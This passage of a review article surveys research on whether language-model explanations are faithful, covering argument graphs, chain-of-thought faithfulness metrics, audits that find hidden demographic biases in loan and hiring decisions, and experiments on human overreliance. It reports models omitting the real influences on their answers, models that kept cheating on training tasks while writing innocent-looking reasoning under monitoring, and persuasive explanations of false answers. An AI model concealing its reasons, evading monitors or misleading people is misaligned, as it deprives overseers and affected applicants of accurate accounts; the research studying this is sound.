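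Qlt-Arg did best on CONFACT, a dataset built around conflicting sources. On the other datasets, using it for every question was no better than giving the language model the passages, and sometimes worse. With ten passages, the graph accepted all of them for 73% of the CONFACT questions, 82% of the AVeriTeC questions and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench questions, so it usually added no useful information. Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejected at least one passage. This version beat the language model with passages in all six settings, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. They chose this restriction after analysing results on the same datasets, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

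Neither of Han and colleagues' methods transferred well to the other's task. Qlt-Arg scored about 75% on the debates, three points below Qnt-Arg. On CONFACT and AVeriTeC, Qnt-Arg scored below the language model given passages. A debate outcome may depend on many arguments of moderate strength, which a gradual semantics can add up. If one source has corrected another, adding up their arguments is a mistake, because the corrected passage should no longer count.

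The design that makes Qlt-Arg accurate also weakens its explanations, because the language model writes the final answer and can ignore the graph. A user who disputes a credibility score can change which passages the graph accepts, but the answer may then change in the wrong direction or not change at all.

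## Arguments in a model's written reasoning and the biases it leaves out

Most language models don't hand their arguments to a fixed calculation, as ArgLLM does. They write a chain of thought and then an answer, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the text. But a chain of thought still contains claims, reasons and sometimes objections, so researchers can try to extract an argument graph from it. A model deciding on a loan might write:

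1. The applicant earns €3,000 a month.
2. Debt repayments come to €1,500 a month.
3. So debts take up half of the applicant's income.
4. But €600 of the repayments went to a loan that has now ended.
5. So debts take up only 30% of the applicant's income.
6. That is affordable, so the bank should approve the loan.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 together support step 5, which supports step 6. Step 5 also attacks step 3, so the mistake in step 3 doesn't affect the conclusion, at least in the written reasoning.

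### From steps to a graph

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) treat each sentence as a step, but split it if its clauses do different jobs, such as stating a result and planning to check it. They give each step one of eight types, including fact, plan, assumption and conclusion, and label the links between steps with 14 types. Every link runs from an earlier step to a later one, so the graph has no loops. The link labels are narrower than those of an ordinary argument graph. A link from a premise to its result is called "infer", and "support" is only for a later step that reaches the same statement independently.

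Four of the researchers labelled 31 chains of thought by hand, with two people on each. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the links. Each pair started from the same division into steps, so these figures don't show whether they would have split the text the same way. Language models then labelled another 1,260 chains. They scored 0.87 out of 1 against the human labels for the types of step, but only 0.65 for the links. An automatically extracted graph will therefore have many wrong or missing links.

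Other methods label the links differently. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts a language model to list the earlier steps that each step directly uses and to rate its confidence in each link. The model leaves out links rated below 0.3. In the loan example, this should give three separate links to step 5, which would not show that step 5 needs all three premises. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem by linking sets of premises to a step. A program then searches backwards from each step to check whether the rest of the text supports it.

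*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives each link in a chain of thought a type and a strength, then predicts the quality of the reasoning from this structure, without the words. Such a predictor might detect that a chain has an unusual shape, but not that the loan that ended cost €200 a month instead of €600.

### Checking the graph

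Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that systems such as ArgLLM compute verdicts from argument graphs whose attack and support labels nobody has checked. They compared two ways of checking argument graphs, using 112 short texts that people had already turned into graphs. They planted one fault at a time, such as a missing field, a link to an argument that doesn't exist, or a loop of supports.

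A language model found at least 96% of each kind of fault in at least one of three attempts. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of them it gave different verdicts on identical attempts. An ordinary program finds all these faults with no false alarms and takes about a millisecond, while the language model took almost three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running the program first and using a language model only for questions the program can't settle.

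One of those questions is whether step 4 is really a reason for step 5, and their experiment did not measure how well a language model answers it. Their graphs also had only three to ten nodes. Chains of thought can be far longer. Lee and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, wrote an average of 456 steps on competition maths problems.

### Whether the steps drive the answer

Even a perfectly labelled graph shows only what the text presents as reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

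- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces a step with its opposite, that step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other factor.
- *Completeness*: the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

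The last condition, soundness, can conflict with the others, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement.

Lee and colleagues studied three *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In their graphs of these chains, 79.6% of the mistaken steps had no path to the final answer, like step 3 in the loan example. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A checker that rejected every chain containing a mistake would therefore reject many correct answers.

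The models' corrections and doubts were also informative. When a model explicitly corrected a recent step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it. Steps were correct 78% of the time when the model then commented on them approvingly, and 46% of the time when it commented negatively.

But these are paths through the text, and the model's computation may follow different ones. To compare them, Lee and colleagues used a technique that blocks a model's attention to one step and measures how much its predictions for a later step change. If the text matched the computation, the largest changes should occur between linked steps. For QwQ-32B on maths problems, this method was not significantly better at finding the links than choosing the nearest earlier steps. Either the text misrepresents the computation or the technique mostly measures how close two steps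 are, and this comparison doesn't show which.

Deleting a step from a model's written reasoning is an imperfect test of whether the step affected the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case where a model gave 12 as the square root of 144 even without the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have several ways to reach the answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the deleted step played no part. A deletion may also change the answer only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would normally write.

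### Measuring dependence that the text does not show

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought or by a shortcut around it. A faithful chain should contain enough information to determine the answer, so that the prompt adds nothing, and the answer should depend causally on the chain. A chain can meet the first requirement without the second, for example if the model reaches an answer first and then writes a convincing case for it.

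Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look inside the chain as well. A language model first identifies each step's *semantic support*, a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. In the loan example, the support for step 6 is step 5. The measure then separates two quantities for each step:

D₂ = I(step; its support | prompt)

D₁ = I(step; the other earlier steps | prompt and support)

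Here I(X; Y | Z) is how much Y helps to predict X when Z is already known. D₂ is the dependence that the text accounts for, and D₁ is the dependence left over. After adding up both quantities over all the steps and the answer, the unfaithfulness score is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If D₂ is 0.9 and D₁ is 0.1, the score is 10%. In the loan example, D₁ would be above zero if the mistaken claim in step 3 still affected the probability of approval after the correction in step 5.

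Liu and colleagues tested the score by giving a model help that it was not allowed to mention. In one condition, they supplied the model's own earlier answer and said that an expert considered it correct. In another, they supplied an outline of its earlier reasoning. The table gives the scores in percent for Qwen3-30B, first for the answer step and then for the whole chain.

| Dataset | No help | Answer supplied | Outline supplied |
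|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1 / 17.7 | 5.0 / 17.2 | 3.4 / 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.9 / 19.7 | 6.2 / 19.6 | 4.0 / 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.5 / 26.0 | 7.7 / 24.2 | 6.1 / 32.8 |

As the researchers predicted, supplying the answer raised the score for the answer step, and supplying an outline raised the score for the whole chain. But several of the changes were small, and the score for a single chain would not show whether the model had received help. The formulas also take the prompt as given, so if a word in the prompt affects the answer directly, without passing through earlier steps, neither D₁ nor D₂ includes that influence. The score is therefore better suited to finding undisclosed links between steps than an undisclosed bias towards something in the application.

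A higher score for the answer step was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Training for faithfulness helped little. On MATH, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 17.3% before training (lower is better), 19.8% after standard training on its own correct solutions, and 19.7% after a version designed to improve faithfulness. A version that also removed unnecessary steps scored 18.3%, which was worse than no training.

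### Training models to reason in executable graphs

The model can also write the graph itself. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) to do this. For arithmetic problems, the model lists the numbers and the operations that combine them, and a program carries out the operations. For logic problems, the graph records which facts and intermediate conclusions lead to the result.

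The model is first trained to imitate example graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for a valid format, a correct result and, on arithmetic problems, intermediate values that match a reference graph. The table gives average percentages for the four models. The last column shows how often the model's written answer matched its graph both before and after the researchers edited the graph.

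| Dataset | Ordinary text, imitation | Ordinary text, reinforcement | Graph, imitation | Graph, reinforcement | Answer follows the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (arithmetic) | 24 | 8 | 33 | 35 | 0 |
| iGSM (arithmetic) | 49 | 32 | 47 | 59 | 48 |
| MATH | 40 | 61 | 14 | 19 | 40 |
| Entailment (proofs) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 | – |
| ProofWriter (proofs) | 48 | 10 | 48 | 61 | 52 |

Graphs gave the best accuracy on four of the five datasets but did badly on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues think the models had memorised solutions to many MATH problems, which would help only when they wrote ordinary text. The proof scores favour graphs somewhat, since a response counts as correct only if its whole proof matches the reference.

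GSM8k+ shows that a model's graph can disagree with its written answer. It takes well-known school maths problems and redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that memorised answers are wrong. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new result 44% of the time, but its written answers were correct only 0.2% of the time and matched the original answers 42% of the time. The model was building a correct graph and then writing an answer from memory, even though its training had rewarded agreement between the two.

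The simplest remedy is to ignore the written answer and use the program's result. That result follows from the graph by construction, as in ArgLLM. But the method works only for problems that reduce to defined operations, such as calculating a debt ratio. Bias is more likely to enter judgments that can't be reduced this way, such as whether an applicant seems trustworthy.

### Testing for a reason that the text omits

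No graph of a chain of thought can contain a reason that the model didn't write down. To find one, a researcher has to change the input:

1. Write two versions of an application that differ in one attribute.
2. Give both to the model and see whether the decision changes.
3. If it does, check whether the text gives that attribute as a reason.

One changed decision proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. The test needs many pairs.

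The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

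Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

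Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found a much wider range of rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final responses, so someone who read only the final responses would miss most of them. The rates also depend on the counting method, since three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

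### An automated search for unmentioned biases

A hint such as "the answer is C" is artificial, and the researcher knows in advance what to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a pipeline that proposes the attributes itself. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and works as follows:

1. **Propose attributes.** A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions on them, and suggests attributes that might matter.
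2. **Write the pairs.** Another model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or weakens it. A third model checks that nothing else has changed. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.
3. **Remove reasons that the model already gives.** If the model cites the attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, the pipeline drops it.
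4. **Test the rest in stages.** The pipeline starts with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at each stage. It drops an attribute early if a significant result has become very unlikely, and stops testing it early if the evidence is already strong.
5. **Check the changed decisions.** The pipeline also drops an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

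The statistical test in step 4, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs with different decisions. If the attribute made no difference, decisions should change about as often in one direction as in the other. A clear imbalance is evidence of a decision bias. Testing many attributes would produce some false alarms, so the pipeline divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes it tests.

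A model counts as citing an attribute if it explicitly dismisses it, as in "the applicant's religion is not a factor," but not if it only repeats the attribute from the application.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different biases. They measured each effect as the difference in acceptance rates, in percentage points.

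| Task | Group or attribute favoured | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Names or affiliations associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
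| University admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Earlier researchers, working by hand with the same job applications, had already found the gender and race effects in hiring, but the language effects were new. All the gender effects favoured women and all the race effects favoured minorities, across tasks and developers.

About a third of the reported confidence intervals include zero, which seems to conflict with the significance tests. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for independent groups, which ignores the pairing and usually makes the intervals too wide. The size of these effects is therefore less certain than their direction.

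To check that the pipeline works, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They told the model to hide the bias in half of 80 cases and to state it openly in the other half. The pipeline found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly filtered out all the open ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%. They also ran the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, and found a gender bias every time and a bias towards proficient English four times.

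A model with few entries in the table may be no less biased than the others. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no unmentioned biases in university admissions largely because it mentions demographic details so often. It brought up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it dismissed such details as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could write this and still be influenced by race, and the pipeline would miss the bias because a dismissal counts as a mention. The pipeline would also miss any bias involving an attribute that the proposing model didn't suggest.

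### One sentence about religion

The religion result comes from Claude Sonnet 4. In the researchers' example, two loan applications had identical financial details and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved one and refused the other. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal, but as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Religion was not among the stated reasons in either text.

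Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed, below the 30% cut-off. The pipeline filtered religion out for the other six models because they cited it too often.

Another pair shows the same pattern with ethnicity. A janitor reports an income of $156,564. In the version where he is Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 calls the income inconsistent with his job, raises the possibility of fraud and refuses the loan. In the version where he is African American, the model calls the income strong and approves the loan. An argument graph of either text would look complete, but the income would be an argument against the loan in one graph and for it in the other, and neither graph would have a node for ethnicity.

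The model did not necessarily conceal religion as its reason in the other 87.6% of changed decisions. Each version received only one response, and the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. If 200 of 2,000 pairs had different decisions, which is within the range that Arcuschin and colleagues observed, a gap of 3.7 points would mean 137 changes in favour of the minority religion and 63 against. Many of these changes could be due to chance, and in those cases the model would have had no influence of religion to report. The test shows that religion affected some decisions, usually without the model saying so, but not which ones.

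Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only decision bias, and they treat each result as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding of discrimination. There seems to be no good reason for religion to affect a loan. Spanish might be useful in some jobs, although the job description didn't list it, and it is at least debatable whether formal writing should count towards a loan. Changing an application may also introduce other differences. For example, a female name might seem more or less usual for a particular occupation. A later section covers tests that compare how a classifier treats whole groups.

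### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. One reason they give is that transformers process information along many paths at once, while the text describes a single sequence of steps. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. But when asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

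Another concern is that researchers rely on these texts too readily. GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 21.7% treated the text as an account of the model's internal computation and had methods or safety claims that depended on this interpretation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint may make a chain of thought incomplete without making it unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. In one of several other tests, they replaced each of those chains with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one.

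They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Write x for the question, x_h for the question with the hint, and c and c_h for the chains that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

In the second formula, the model gets the chain it wrote after seeing the hint, but not the hint. For example, the hinted answer might have a probability of 0.10 without the hint, 0.30 with the hint and the old chain, and 0.40 with the new chain and no hint. Subtracting 0.10 from each of the last two gives a direct effect of 0.20 and an indirect effect of 0.30. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for every small model and dataset, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The chains therefore influenced the models'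 answers.

This is good evidence that the text matters, but it doesn't make the text a good explanation. In the loan example, the sentence about religion might lead the model to write a harsher assessment of the applicant's debts, which leads to a refusal. The assessment would be a cause of the refusal, and a large indirect effect would confirm it, but the applicant would still not learn that religion made the assessment harsher.

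Zaman and Srivastava's other main result has a similar limit. They sampled several chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, the estimate reached almost 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for the small models when the hint was hidden in formatting. They take the increase from extra samples as a sign that single chains are often incomplete. That may be right, and an auditor could sample repeatedly to look for hidden reasons, but an applicant normally gets only one letter. The language model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions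 held.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using them for communication and monitoring. On hard tasks, a model may need to write out its steps to reach an answer, in which case the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues cite research in which chains of thought revealed that models were cheating on their training tasks. But they also note that when developers made such monitoring part of the training reward, models learned to keep cheating while writing innocent-looking text.

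Partly faithful text can thus be useful evidence about the reasons it states, but it is much weaker evidence about the reasons it leaves out. If a model writes that it is refusing a loan because of the applicant's religion, the bank has good reason to investigate. But if the text mentions only debts, the bank still has to change the sentence about religion in the application and rerun it many times to check whether religion affects the decision.

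## Whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

A bank may use a model only to advise a loan officer, who makes the final decision. The explanation is then meant to help the officer accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Even a faithful explanation may fail at this, for instance if the officer doesn't read it, and an unfaithful one may persuade the officer to accept bad advice.

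### Reliance, trust and accuracy

*Reliance* is how often a person follows the system's answer. *Overreliance* is following a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Accuracy* is how often the person's final decision is correct.

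This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what might happen when a bank adds an explanation to a model's advice. A loan officer decides 100 applications with the model's advice, which is correct for 50 of them.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice when it is right (50 cases) | 35 | 40 |
| Follows the advice when it is wrong (50 cases) | 15 | 20 |
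| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 70 | 70 |

The officer follows the advice in 60 cases instead of 50 but still makes 70 correct decisions, because five new mistakes cancel out five new successes. A researcher who recorded only agreement would conclude that the explanation made the system more acceptable, while one who recorded only accuracy would conclude that it had no effect. Both would miss the rise in overreliance from 30% to 40%.

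The two changes cancel out only because the model is right half the time. If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, and the explanation adds d to the rate of following both right and wrong advice, then accuracy on a yes-or-no decision changes by

p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1)·d.

Here d is 10 percentage points. The same change in the officer's behaviour would raise accuracy by 5 points with a model that is right 75% of the time, and lower it by 4 points with one that is right 30% of the time. The officer is no better at spotting errors in any of these cases.

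Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow it. In a claim-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), people who reported more trust in the system followed it more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed people's reliance without changing the trust they reported.

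People can also be confident in wrong answers they reach with an AI's help. In a pilot study with 16 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded 13 cases in which ChatGPT's first answer was wrong. The participant ended up with the wrong answer in nine of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 for people who followed ChatGPT's correct answers. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that people felt less sure when they were being misled.

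*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems) from its utility (whether it helps someone achieve a goal, such as deciding correctly). Much of the evidence that people like explanations is about plausibility.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

An experiment on used cars shows why the split between right and wrong advice matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone received advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Half the participants also read an explanation.

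The explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Participants who saw explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They followed wrong advice 62.3% of the time, compared with 60.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found no evidence that the explanations affected reliance on right and wrong advice differently. Accuracy probably rose because the explanations made people agree somewhat more often with a system that was usually right.

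Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one that GPT-5.1 had reached from the photographs alone and one from the technical details alone. Seeing these verdicts raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%, both statistically significant increases. Overall accuracy rose by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy alone would make the feature look mildly useful, even though it made people worse at catching the system's mistakes.

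Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI's advice, but none of the four groups did better than 66.9%. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. They therefore lost more correct answers through underreliance than through overreliance. A company could raise accuracy in this setting by making its system more persuasive, but then there would be little point in having a person check it.

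### Neutral, mild and extreme persuasion

If explanations work partly by persuasion, more persuasive ones might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 participants and two datasets. Half the participants judged from a table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right about 70% to 75% of the time for incomes and a little less often for students.

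For each dataset, one group of 40 participants saw the prediction alone. Three other groups of 40 also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Marusich and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four types of advice (p = 0.44), although they had predicted that accuracy would fall as persuasion increased. Their prediction that reliance would keep rising with persuasion was only partly correct. Participants followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but the increase for mildly persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and reliance tapered off with the extreme ones.

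The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Explanations raised reliance on both, by at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This would explain how reliance could rise without improving accuracy, although an exploratory result needs repeating. An equal rise for right and wrong predictions would also be hard to rule out. If a model is right 70% of the time, following it 5 percentage points more often in both cases would add only 2 points to accuracy, which an experiment of this size could miss.

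The results for the extreme explanations are also hard to interpret. The prompt for them led GPT-4o to use exaggerated and manipulative language, so they differed from the other explanations in more than persuasiveness, and the exaggeration may have put readers off. People took much longer to decide after reading them, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared. They could have been rereading the text or doubting it.

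About 30% of participants did better than the AI when given only its prediction and 31% when given a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive kinds of explanation. The difference is not significant, but it gives no reason to think that persuasive wording helps.

### Changing a first answer

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's makes it easier to tell what the advice changed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) did this with 283 people, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The system was right in 11 of 15 cases. When it disagreed with participants' first answers, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if the system was right and 34% if it was wrong.

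People had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they rejected about half of the good suggestions and accepted a third of the bad ones. These figures combine all the groups, including 72 people who saw no explanation, so they don't measure the effect of explanations. Comparing the groups comes closer to measuring that effect. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: highlighting in the table of facts, a bar chart, or a written text. All three showed how much each fact had counted.

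Text explanations were the most persuasive for people with no experience of AI. Those who read them switched 76.7% of the time when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. For people with AI experience, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%.

However, the researchers did not run a statistical test on this four-way split. They also ran the study in two rounds with different versions of the AI. The groups with highlighting or no explanation were in the first round and the text and bar chart groups were in the second, so some of the apparent effect of text could come from the change of version.

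Many participants hardly looked at the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option inside one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In that case, the AI's suggestion agreed with their first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that did. A loan officer who has already decided to refuse an application may therefore be unlikely to notice a discriminatory reason in an explanation that supports the refusal.

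### Labelling the news

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the case of the invented loan figures. The researchers asked 124 people to label short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Participants answered once, then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and answered again. The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher.

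GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's in 184 of the 372 judgements, or about half. Participants matched it 173 times before they saw GPT-4o's answer and 173 times afterwards. The total hides two opposite changes:

| | First answer matched the publisher's label | Final answer matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matched (184 judgements) | 125 | 140 |
| GPT-4o did not match (188 judgements) | 48 | 33 |

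Participants' confidence rose by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when GPT-4o matched the publisher's label and by 0.45 when it did not. Some of that rise may have come from rereading the extract, since no group reread it without the AI.

People changed 19.9% of their answers after a detailed explanation and 7.5% after a brief one. Among those who had initially disagreed with GPT-4o, 32 of 76 adopted its label after a detailed explanation, compared with 10 of 68 after a brief one. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o wrote the two kinds of explanation separately and gave different labels for 8 of the 60 extracts, but the difference remained when the researchers left those extracts out.

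Wang and colleagues avoid calling a mismatch an error, since a conservative paper can publish a neutral article. Two trained researchers who labelled the same extracts agreed with the publisher-level labels 90% and 82% of the time. Longer explanations were associated with more switching, but the experiment had no group that saw GPT-4o's label without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the switching the label alone would have caused.

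### Explanations of false answers

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw only an AI system's label, "this is true" or "this is false", with people who also saw a reason written by GPT-3. The 1,192 participants rated how true a statement was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw the feedback and could then revise their rating. About half of them rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. The feedback was false about half the time.

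False labels changed people's beliefs even without explanations. Danry and colleagues estimate that the labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding false explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, so the effect of the labels alone was more than twice the added effect of the explanations.

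The paper's title refers to a different result, that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned that comparison. The difference could also arise simply because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when an honest explanation confirms their view. The researchers suggest instead that false explanations may be more novel or emotional.

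People were less convinced by explanations that didn't support the label. An explanation is *logically valid* here if the label must be true whenever the explanation is true. One headline said that the broadcaster Newsmax was planning to expand to take advantage of support for Donald Trump. GPT-3 called it true, explaining that Newsmax had supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both facts could be true without any plan to expand, so this explanation would be invalid. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. The effect was not significant for true headlines.

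This suggests that readers check whether a reason supports the conclusion, at least when the explanation is a sentence or two long. They can do that without outside knowledge. Checking whether the reason itself is true is harder, and a valid argument can reach a false conclusion if its premise is false. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead, and those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a false explanation.

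This early experiment used GPT-3, which is far weaker than today's models, and the researchers selected its better explanations, so the results describe GPT-3 at its most convincing. At least one of the paper's printed trivia examples is also wrong. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This mistake does not affect the figures above, which come from the news headlines.

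A later study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), supports the same conclusion. More than 200 participants saw language-model explanations that presented wrong answers persuasively, and trusted them almost as much as ordinary explanations of correct answers, especially on harder tasks and in factual fields such as medicine. The study mainly measured trust ratings, so it is weaker evidence about how many wrong decisions people would make.

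GPT-5.1's explanations for its own wrong answers about car prices had no significant effect on overreliance, but Mishra and colleagues did not ask it to mislead anyone. Participants accepted 60% of the wrong advice when it came without an explanation. A stronger model can probably write a better case for a false answer, but these experiments don't establish how much more persuasive it would be, because none of them compared weaker and stronger models on the same task.

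### Why explanations persuade

Researchers have suggested several reasons why an explanation might persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right.

There is fairly direct evidence that length matters. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Wang and colleagues' detailed explanations fit this pattern, although they also contained more reasons. But length can't be the only factor. Danry and colleagues' true and false explanations did not differ significantly in length, and Marusich and colleagues' neutral and persuasive explanations differed little in length.

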